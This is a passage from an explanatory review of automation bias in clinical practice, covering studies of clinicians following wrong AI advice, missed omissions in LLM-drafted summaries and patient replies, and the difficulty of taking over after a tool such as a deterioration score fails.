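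Both results could also have arisen because working with the AI made readers less willing to recall women in general, which would lead them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The researchers themselves concluded that readers may dismiss false marks. They advised manufacturers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, but warned against adding more marks to do so. The median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

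Clinicians who sometimes follow a tool's wrong advice can still do better overall with it than without it, provided the tool is wrong rarely enough. In a randomized Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. The Nottingham test set contained far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see.

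### How often wrong advice changes a decision

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) is a systematic review of research from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. Most studies found that decision support improved performance overall, but researchers often overlooked the new errors it could introduce.

Goddard's doctoral thesis describes a search that found 74 relevant studies, 30 of them in healthcare, but only four were similar enough to combine. Three concerned computer readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and one concerned nurses checking orders for drug infusions. Participants who received wrong advice made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those without the advice. After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision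 by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

This is a relative increase, and the absolute difference was only about 12 percentage points. Most participants who agreed with the wrong advice would probably have made the same mistake without it. Counting every agreement with wrong advice as automation bias would therefore have overstated the effect more than fourfold.

That caution applies to one of the few results from real practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article about LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly diagnosed as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10%. We can't tell from these figures how many of the ECGs the clinicians would have misread on their own.

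Goddard found mixed results for computer-aided detection. In four studies, inaccurate output reduced the share of true cases people caught and the share of healthy cases they cleared. In four others, the software helped people catch more true cases but also led to more false alarms. Some studies looked for automation bias and found none. According to one of these studies, this may be because the software's false marks generally fell on different spots from those people found suspicious, which made them easy to dismiss.

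Goddard favours separating bias from ordinary error by counting negative consultations, in which a clinician changes a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice. Earlier medical studies found rates between 6% and 11%.

### Whether automation bias requires a heavy workload

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, compared human-factors and healthcare research and found automation bias in some experiments where people had a single task, though not in all of them. This challenged the view of many human-factors researchers that automation bias arose only when people had several things to do at once. Parasuraman and Manzey had similarly linked complacency to competition between tasks.

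They suggested that the effort needed to verify the automation might explain the difference. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on an image in a few seconds. To verify a drug alert, a doctor may have to compare eight drugs with one another and with the patient's allergies, test results and other conditions. When checking takes a lot of work, accepting the advice is tempting even for someone with nothing else to do. Doing several tasks at once would add to the burden, so this explanation is also compatible with the older findings.

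The prescribing experiment did not confirm the idea. Some patients had three drugs on their lists and others had eight, which gave students more information to compare, but neither the longer lists nor interruptions to calculate a dose increased errors caused by faulty alerts. Students did spend a smaller share of their time on the drug reference with the longer lists, 20% compared with 34%, so the extra work seems to have affected how much they checked. The researchers suspected that even the short lists were hard enough to produce the full effect, since students without alerts missed about half of the dangerous drugs with either list length. A fairer test would include a task that takes almost no effort to verify.

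### Overturned judgements in pathology

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report a much lower estimate in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories use such estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for genetic testing. One common method requires at least 25%, and a sample with less can give a false negative.

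Each expert first estimated the percentage in 20 images without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with a working AI model. About half of the model's predictions were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. The experts had only 10 seconds per image for half of the images in each round.

The researchers counted a case as automation bias if the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the 25% threshold but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI, or about 7%. In another 29, the AI led an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. The AI therefore led experts into slightly more errors at the threshold than it corrected, although it brought their estimates closer to the truth on average.

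Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, as there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. But the reversed estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues attribute this to heavier reliance on the AI, whose prediction had a weight of 0.48 in their statistical model of the experts' final estimates under time pressure and 0.41 without it. The difference in error size could easily be due to chance, because each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely within both. The finding that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure is more secure because it draws on the full data.

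Relying on the AI this much is not necessarily a bias. If two estimates are independent and equally good, it is best to average them, which gives each a weight of 0.5. More worryingly, the experts still moved towards the AI's predictions when these were poor, although they moved less.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The 7% in the pathology experiment and the 80% of ratings that Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists got wrong differ in large part because the studies counted different things and used different denominators. The behaviour in the two studies may therefore be more similar than the percentages make it seem.

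In a hypothetical example, a tool gives advice in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. Working alone, doctors would answer 70 of those 100 correctly. With the tool's wrong advice, they abandon 30 of those correct answers and get only 40 right. When the tool's advice is right, they are correct 90% of the time. These results could yield any of the following figures.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
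|---|---|---|
| How often are doctors wrong when the tool is wrong? | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| How much lower is accuracy with wrong advice than with right advice? | 90% − 40% | 50 points |
| How often do doctors give up a correct answer when the tool is wrong? | 30 of 70 | 43% |
| How much does wrong advice add to the unaided error rate? | 60% − 30% | 30 points |
| In what share of all cases does the tool overturn a correct answer? | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |

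Dratsch and colleagues compared right with wrong advice, as in the second row. The prescribing experiment and the Nottingham study compared wrong advice with none, as in the fourth. Rosbach and colleagues used the last calculation, so their denominator included cases in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, neither of which could have counted as automation bias. They did not report how many of the 560 assessments paired an initially correct expert with wrong AI advice, but if there were 150, the experts gave up their correct answer in a quarter of them. Another study, from Milan, used only deliberately wrong advice, and AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that radiologists followed it in about a third of cases.

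The pathology figure also depends on how a reversal is defined. An expert who moved from 40% to 80% because of a bad prediction did not cross the threshold, so that error was not counted. The count could also include changes the AI did not cause, because people do not give identical estimates two weeks apart. An expert who first answered 26% might have answered 24% the second time even without AI, and the change would have been attributed to the AI if its prediction was wrong in the same direction. A second round without AI would have shown how many of the 38 reversals were ordinary inconsistency.

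The share of all cases also depends on how often the tool is wrong. If the imaginary tool made 50 errors instead of 100 and doctors responded the same way, the last figure in the table would fall from 3% to 1.5%, while the 43% would stay the same. A hospital that wants to estimate how many patients will be harmed by wrong advice needs a figure like the 3%, calculated with its own tool's error rate. If it is relying on doctors to catch the tool's errors, it needs the 43%, which is how often a doctor who knew the right answer would fail to act on it.

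## Reviewing charts, summaries and diagnoses written by language models

Hospitals now ask clinicians to review summaries, suggested diagnoses, consultation notes and replies to patients drafted by LLMs. How well clinicians can do this depends largely on what they can compare the text with. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram in seconds, but a doctor checking an LLM's summary of a hospital stay has to find the evidence in separate notes, test results and drug charts, which can run to dozens of documents.

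### Why text is harder to check than a mark

An LLM's errors are usually as well written as the correct sentences around them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports on three commercial AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations. Two of the three had documented a physical examination during telephone calls. They had presented the patient's history as the doctor's findings, and a later reader would have no reason to doubt them.

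False statements also take more work to check than true ones. If a summary mentions a stroke in 2019 and the patient did have one, the reviewer can stop at the first letter that confirms it. If the patient never had a stroke, the reviewer has to go through the whole record to be sure that no such letter exists.

When a summary omits something, the reviewer has no sentence to check. Detection software can likewise leave a cancer unmarked, but a radiologist has the whole mammogram on the screen and reads it as part of the job. A summary is meant to save the doctor from reading the record. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated general practice records in England, clinicians took more than seven minutes on average to read a patient's notes. A standard appointment there lasts 10 minutes.

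Omissions are common too. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

### A discharge summary without the warfarin

Suppose the 78-year-old woman who takes warfarin has recovered from her pneumonia, and an LLM drafts the summary for her family doctor. Her antibiotic had strengthened the warfarin's effect, so the hospital team paused the warfarin on day two. On day five they decided that she should restart it at home. The draft accurately describes the pneumonia, the antibiotic and the follow-up X-ray, and it correctly lists six drugs to take at home, but it leaves warfarin off the list.

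To notice the gap and fix it, a reviewer might have to open all of these documents.

| Document | What it contains | What the reviewer still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| List of drugs before admission | Warfarin, 3 mg a day | Whether the team stopped it on purpose |
| Admission note | The irregular heart rhythm for which she takes it | Whether she should still take it |
| Hospital drug chart | Warfarin paused on day two, with no later doses | Whether the team meant the pause to be permanent |
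| Clotting tests | Blood too slow to clot on day two, back in range on day five | Whether anyone decided to restart it |
| Ward-round note, day five | An instruction to restart warfarin at home | Nothing |

A reviewer could notice the question from the first document but could answer it only from the last, and has no particular reason to open either. Checking the six listed drugs against the record would uncover no mistake, because all six are right. To find the omission, the reviewer has to start from the record and look for each important fact in the summary.

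Medical knowledge can sometimes provide a cue that something is missing. If the draft mentions the irregular heart rhythm, an experienced doctor may wonder why a 78-year-old woman with that condition isn't taking a blood thinner. If the draft omits the heart rhythm too, the page looks complete. Such cues are fairly common in consultation notes. Fox and colleagues mapped a set of clinical notes and found that 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place.

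The reviewer's memory also matters. The doctor who paused the warfarin may remember doing so, but a night doctor who signs the summary for a colleague has only the record. The family doctor knows that the woman used to take warfarin but may assume that the hospital stopped it deliberately.

### How many omissions reviewers find

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured how many omissions clinicians find when they are looking for them. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 AI-written summaries of consultations or hospital stays. With the source text in front of them, they highlighted anything important that the summary lacked. In the 38 reviews they did without software assistance, they found an average of 50.4% of the omissions and took 11.4 minutes per review. Individually, they found 70%, 63% and 20%.

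The conditions were favourable in most respects. The clinicians were co-authors of the paper, knew their task was to find omissions and had no patients waiting. However, an LLM had written the list of omissions used as the answer key, and the clinicians seem to have had different ideas of what was important. Only 15% of the sentences they highlighted were on the list.

The review time is a problem even if the true detection rate was higher. The clinicians spent 8.4 seconds per source sentence. Bedi and colleagues also tested their software on hospital discharge summaries whose sources averaged about 359 sentences. At the same pace, a clinician would need about 50 minutes to review one summary.

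In the other 37 reviews, software flagged sentences it classified as missing from the summary. The clinicians highlighted 60% of the omissions themselves, though the improvement could be due to chance. Their highlights and the flags together covered 79% of the omissions. The clinicians highlighted only about half of the flagged sentences, but ignoring a flag was often reasonable, since only 18% of flags pointed to an omission on the list.

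Clinicians also disagree with one another about which omissions matter. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that software had found in 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Both considered 71 of these clinically meaningful, and only one of them considered another 70 meaningful. In 24 of the 25 summaries, there was at least one omission that both considered meaningful. Because the software pointed out each possible omission, the study does not show how many the clinicians would have noticed on their own.

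The error rate depends heavily on how researchers count. *One note in three* (2026) is a census of 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from 142 consultations. An initial search found 5,898 possible errors, and a panel upheld 618 of them. Many of those were repeats, and grouping them left about 265 distinct errors. By this method, 31% of the notes had at least one error, and the largest group of errors was missing or wrong information about allergies and drugs. Counting every item from the initial search would have produced a far higher rate.

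A hospital could use a second LLM to do the checking. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs for such a checker on nearly 500 pairs of notes, each pair containing one intact note and one with a single planted error. When the error was an added or altered statement, the checkers ranked the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the design. For omissions, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. They did better when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, as a person would have to do to notice the missing warfarin. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods detected only 37% of the notes with omissions.

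Checking a summary against the record helps only if the record is right. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes tests in which researchers added AI-written content to old hospital records, including possible diagnoses that the records were not meant to support. A clinician who examined 24 of the additions found that 10 had carried over into later AI summaries, all worded as possibilities. The clinician also judged that only 14 of the 24 were unsupported, so the experiment gives a poor estimate of how often this happens. It does show one way review can fail, because a doctor who traced such a diagnosis to its source would find it in the record.

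### Notes and replies to patients

Reviewers can remove many errors when they have other evidence at hand. *For the record*, a review of research on voice tools for clinical notes, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. Checking may help less with LLM notes, because wrong words in a transcript often make no sense, which makes them easier to spot than a fluent error or a missing fact. The paper also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reader has to recognise what is absent.

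Replies to patients are shorter, and the message that prompted the reply is usually on the same screen. Even so, reviewers missed most of the errors in a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, which gave 20 primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, which *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, describes: one misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

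PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 physicians would catch the errors in four flawed AI-generated drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error. On average, they missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each draft but left the error in. A hospital therefore cannot treat an edit as proof that someone checked the content.

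All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so we can't tell from the simulation how many would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians caught omissions at about the same rate as factual errors, which casts some doubt on the idea that omissions are especially hard for people to find. But there were only four errors, and the physicians could find what was missing by rereading a short message, whereas the missing warfarin would take much longer to find.

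In live use, clinicians seem more selective. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that they rarely used AI drafts in pilots and nearly always edited those they did use. In a Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the draft for 58% of the messages, but only a quarter of all 919 kept more than a tenth of the draft's text.

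The drafts that clinicians choose also appear to be better than average. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) found 0.27 errors per draft among those clinicians used and 0.69 among those they didn't. An automated checker counted these errors, which included a lack of empathy and excessive brevity as well as clinical mistakes. The researchers had expected clinicians to avoid drafts with obvious flaws but miss subtle errors of clinical reasoning, and the lower overall error rate is compatible with that.

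Careful review also uses up the time that drafts are meant to save. One study in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* examined 10,679 replies and found that physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. They tended to keep the draft's pleasantries and rewrite its substance. *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*, from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, reports that Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 messages and found that editing a draft can take longer than writing a reply from scratch. A clinician under pressure then saves time only by ignoring or skimming the draft.

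### Planted errors in suggested diagnoses

Physicians may have no source document against which to check a suggested diagnosis. In a 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested how well physicians cope with wrong suggestions. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

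Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The mean score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice.

These averages probably understate the effect on a physician of reading a wrong diagnosis. Half of the cases in the flawed group had no planted error, and NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. But few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong half the time, so the gap is a poor guide to average performance in practice.

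The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but not enough. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, added a prompt meant to make trained physicians more careful. Both groups in the first trial read equally fluent text, so that trial cannot confirm the implication of NEJM Clinician's phrase "fluency trap" that fluent wording misled the physicians. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluency worsens automation bias but found no study that tested this directly.

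Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu made the more basic objection that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so the gap need not be specific to automation. This objection also applies to Dratsch's experiment.

A third group could settle this if its members received the same flawed recommendations, word for word, but believed that an experienced physician had written them. If they also scored about 73%, the trial would have measured deference to advice in general. A clearly higher score would mean that the AI label had caused part of the harm. A group given no advice, which Dratsch's experiment also lacked, would show how far flawed advice lowers physicians' scores below their unaided level.

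In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was inaccurate for two of the X-rays. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the physicians believed it came from an AI system. This belief did not significantly affect their accuracy, even though radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from AI. Among radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both cases with inaccurate advice, as did 42% of the other physicians.

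This result supports the objection, although it predates ChatGPT and physicians may now see AI differently. Even if the objection is right, the danger may be greater with an LLM, because it can offer an opinion on every patient, whereas a doctor asks a colleague about an occasional difficult case.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the tool

If a clinician accepts a wrong output, patient outcomes might later reveal the mistake. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. The physicians decided whether to give an experimental drug to each of a series of imaginary patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

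The classification had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
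| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians believed the labels in both experiments, and in the second they also believed that an ineffective drug worked. Only the 105 physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability. Their average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Those who rated it higher did not follow it significantly more often.

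In the first experiment, the physicians' decisions made the mistake harder to see. A physician who followed the average pattern would treat about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 others. About 19 patients in the first group would then recover, compared with 14 in the second, which would seem to confirm the AI's classification. The difference arises only because fewer patients in the second group received the drug. To see this, the physician would have to compare recovery rates among treated patients alone, which were 70% in both groups.

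Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been sensible for the physicians to trust the classification at first, since they knew nothing else about the disease or the patients. That reason is weaker for the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing all the outcomes. No group in the experiments saw labels from a human expert, so the Zwaan objection applies here too. In an earlier version, members of the public saw labels that the researchers did not describe as AI-based, and the results followed the same pattern.

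### The effort of correcting an error

A reviewer who spots an error often has to fix it, while accepting the text takes one click. A doctor who notices that warfarin is missing must find the dose and the restart date and may have to call the ward. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how this extra work affects acceptance, though outside medicine. In the experiment, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect.

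Workers who had to supply the figure accepted more of the wrong ones but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the other workers, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The added effort made people more inclined to accept whatever they saw. In a hospital, that could do harm even if overall accuracy stayed the same, because overlooking the missing warfarin is far worse than making a needless query.

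The kind of error mattered much more than the effort of correcting it. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for which figures counted. A bonus for the most accurate workers did not help. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, whereas in Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI had no significant effect on their treatment decisions. Clinicians know far more about their work than these workers knew about emissions, and they have more to lose from a mistake. But each worker had the relevant table on the same screen as the AI's figure, whereas a doctor correcting a summary may first have to find the right document.

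## Taking over a case after the tool has failed

When a clinician misses a tool's error, someone may still rescue the patient later by taking over the case. This takes four steps: noticing the failure, working out what is wrong, regaining an understanding of the patient's condition, and choosing and carrying out a treatment. Most experiments on takeover start after the first step, because the participants know that the automation has stopped.

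### A patient whose score stayed low

Suppose a 67-year-old man is recovering from bowel surgery on a ward that uses a deterioration score. The score estimates how likely he is to become seriously ill, based on his breathing, test results and, most heavily, his pulse. At 6 p.m. on the third day, the surgical join in his bowel starts to leak and infection spreads through his abdomen. Because he takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, his pulse barely rises and his score stays low all night.

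| Step | What happens | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure (18:00 to 02:00) | Nurses check patients with low scores every six hours. At 23:30 a nurse finds him in more pain and breathing faster, sees the low score and gives him a painkiller. At 02:00 he is confused, and the nurse calls the doctor. | 8 hours |
| Working out what is wrong (02:00 to 03:15) | The night doctor sees two patients with high scores first, then examines him and suspects a leak. | 1 hour 15 minutes |
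| Rebuilding the picture (03:15 to 03:45) | The doctor, who has never met him, searches three days of records for his operation, drugs, allergies and kidney function. | 30 minutes |
| Choosing and acting (03:45 to 04:30) | The doctor phones the surgeon and orders antibiotics and fluids, and the nurse starts them. | 45 minutes |

About three-quarters of the ten and a half hours pass before anyone realises that he is seriously ill. The low score causes delay in three ways. It lengthens the gap between checks, so staff collect less of the information that could expose the error. It also makes his fast breathing at 23:30 seem less alarming and puts him third in the doctor's queue.

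Some of the delay would have happened anyway. On a ward without the score, nurses might have checked him every four hours and called the doctor at 21:30. He would then have been ill for three and a half hours before anyone noticed, so the score would account for the other four and a half hours.

The doctor has to decide whether to disregard the score, but does not need to know why it is low. Someone can investigate the beta blocker's effect on the software the next day. The steps can overlap. For example, a doctor who suspects a serious infection may order antibiotics before reading the whole record.

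People can find it hard to disregard a machine they think knows more than they do. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke describes an experiment in which teams of three used a simulated remotely piloted aircraft to photograph targets. When part of a display failed, team members worked around the problem by telling each other the missing information. In other cases, an "autonomous" teammate, played by a person working for the researchers, misunderstood requests. Teams overcame this only by repeating the request until the teammate complied, and many moved on without the photograph. Some participants thought they must be at fault, because they were new to the task and the AI should know better. A junior doctor alone at night might reason similarly about a low score from the tool.

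### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who watch automation do a task can lose track of it and become less ready to act, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Much of this comes from losing situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A clinician with situation awareness would know that the man on the ward is breathing 28 times a minute, that fast breathing and worsening pain after bowel surgery may indicate a leak, and that he could soon go into shock.

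In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied the problem with a navigation task. Participants made decisions with the help of an expert system, software that applies specialist knowledge to a problem, and had different amounts of control over it. When the system failed and they had to decide for themselves, they took longer. Slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness, and how much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept.

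Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations for the problem, including loss of skill, complacency and changes in feedback from the system. They concluded that a shift from active to passive processing most likely caused the lower awareness in their experiment. Someone given a finished route only has to judge whether it looks acceptable and does not have to work out how its parts fit together, as the person planning it would. Complacency is usually attributed to competing tasks, but participants had no other task competing for their attention, so that explanation does not fit well. A doctor who checks every recommendation could therefore still become less aware of what is happening in a case.

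The crash of Air France Flight 447 is an extreme example of a sudden handover. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the aircraft's airspeed probes as it crossed the Atlantic at night. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two pilots to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. One of them raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, so its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew did not recover from the stall, and the aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

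The pilots knew at once that the autopilot had stopped, but had almost no time to understand the situation. On the ward, the staff take eight hours to notice the problem, but the doctor then has time to examine the man, ask him questions and phone a colleague. Takeover in hospitals is usually slower than in a cockpit, and a silent failure may give no clear moment to begin. The doctor may also start with less knowledge than a pilot who has been in the cockpit throughout the flight. The night doctor, for example, had no earlier knowledge of this patient.

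The medical record can help the doctor build that picture, but AI may have helped write it. Suppose an LLM drafted the evening handover note and described the man as "recovering well" because of his low score. The doctor might treat the note and the score as two separate reasons for reassurance, even though both come from the same error. The doctor would need information that did not pass through either tool to find the error, such as the man's breathing rate or the feel of his abdomen.

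### Whether more automation makes takeover harder

If people fall out of the loop because automation does their thinking, takeover should become harder as the degree of automation rises. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. Onnasch led a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that tested this prediction. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later summarised the result as support for it.

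The experiments measured different things on different scales, so the meta-analysis compared rank orders using Kendall's tau. Suppose an experiment tests three aids, A, B and C, in order of increasing automation, and people perform best with C and worst with B. The more automated aid did better in two of the three pairs (A–C and B–C) and worse in one (A–B). Tau is the share of pairs in which it did better minus the share in which it did worse, or 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33. A tau of 1 means performance improved with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

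| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, while the automation worked | 16 | 0.509 |
| Return-to-manual performance, after it stopped | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |

If there were no ties, a tau of 0.509 would mean people did better with the more automated system in about three pairs out of four, and a tau of −0.337 would mean they did worse after losing the more automated system in about two pairs out of three. Tau measures how consistent the pattern was, not how large the effects were, so a two-second delay in takeover could produce the same tau as a two-minute delay.

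The evidence for worse takeover is weaker than the evidence for better routine performance. Return-to-manual performance fell with more automation in five of the nine experiments, hardly changed in three and improved in one. Situation awareness fell in five of 11 and rose in two, and the average decline only just reached statistical significance in a test for a decline alone. Some experiments did not measure awareness directly. The meta-analysis treated errors such as following wrong advice as signs of lost awareness, although automation bias could cause them in someone who understood the situation well.

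### The boundary between analysis and action

The meta-analysis also suggested that the harm increases sharply when automation moves from analysing information to selecting actions. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. One proposed reason is that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they receive.

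A sepsis score is on the analysis side of the boundary because the doctor still has to decide what to do about it, while software that proposes an antibiotic, a dose and a fluid order for the doctor to approve is on the other side. If the boundary matters as much as the meta-analysis suggests, a hospital that relies on doctors to take over when a tool fails should be more cautious about the software that proposes treatment, even if both tools are equally accurate.

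However, the −0.90 is based on narrow evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. In one of them, the trouble appeared at a later stage than the proposed boundary.

That experiment was the first of two that Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, reported. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, the students had to diagnose it, order a repair and keep the oxygen level and other conditions stable for the minute that the repair took. One group worked without an aid throughout. For the other three, the aid did the following:

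| Aid | What the software did | What the student did |
|---|---|---|
| Information analysis | Diagnosed the fault | Chose the actions and carried them out |
| Action selection | Diagnosed the fault and listed the actions | Carried out the actions |
| Action implementation | Diagnosed the fault, listed the actions and carried them out | Confirmed the plan |

Each student completed five 40-minute blocks. The aided groups worked by hand in the first, used their aid in the next three and worked by hand again in the last. In the aided blocks, the group with the most automated aid identified faults in an average of 21 seconds, compared with about 28 seconds for the other two aided groups.

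When the aids were gone, all three groups diagnosed as many faults correctly as they had at the start, and did so faster. They differed in how well they kept the capsule stable. Students who had used either of the less automated aids did this considerably better than in the first block, presumably because of practice, while those who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse. The researchers described this evidence as weak, and they had combined the two less automated groups to make the comparison. The aid that selected actions caused no more difficulty than the one that only diagnosed faults, so the result does not support a boundary between analysis and action selection. It suggests that people fall behind at the particular work the software does for them, in this case carrying out the actions.

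*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, also tested 30 people on a simulated control task. Participants recovered less well from automation failure when the automation had been carrying out the actions. In medicine, this might matter most for tools that adjust a ventilator or a drug infusion, because a clinician who takes over has to make those adjustments by hand.

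The Berlin students had more trouble noticing an error than taking over. Near the end of the fourth block, each aid gave one wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed it. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. The degree of automation made no significant difference. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but they spent no longer on those readings than usual. Students who rejected the diagnosis slowed down when the readings contradicted it.

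By contrast, in the final block everyone knew that the aid was unavailable, and an alarm still sounded for each fault. The test of return-to-manual performance therefore resembled an announced failure, in which people do not have to notice the problem themselves. It also followed only two hours of aided work, which is too little to show how years of use might affect a clinician's skill.

### Lorenz's contrary result

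In 2002, Lorenz and colleagues used essentially the same task to compare an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended actions with one that also carried out the actions unless the operator vetoed them. According to Manzey and colleagues, people who had used the *more* automated aid performed better after it failed completely. They had apparently spent more time checking the diagnoses, which may have kept them aware of what the system was doing.

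The difference may have come from the veto rather than the automation. The aid waited for a fixed time before acting, so operators could not save time by approving quickly and had little reason not to use the wait to check. In the Berlin experiment, students could confirm a plan as soon as it appeared. Strong practice effects in Lorenz's study also make the comparison harder to interpret.

Lorenz's team published two sets of results that year, and the meta-analysis gave them return-to-manual taus of −0.33 and 0.33. Manzey and colleagues cite this work first as an exception to the usual pattern and later as similar to their own findings. It is therefore weak evidence that more automation helps with takeover, but it shows that details such as a waiting period could matter as much as the degree of automation.

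### The dispute over professional operators

Most of the people in these experiments were students who had learned an unfamiliar task in a few hours. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had used other participants, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. They found little sign of the lumberjack effect in those four. Routine performance improved with more automation in one, declined in another and did not change consistently in the other two. Only the study of air traffic controllers measured return-to-manual performance, and its tau was zero.

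A tau of zero is weak evidence that automation had no effect, because the meta-analysis counted any statistically insignificant difference as a tie. One of the four experiments had six participants and another had three in each condition, so either could easily have missed a real effect.

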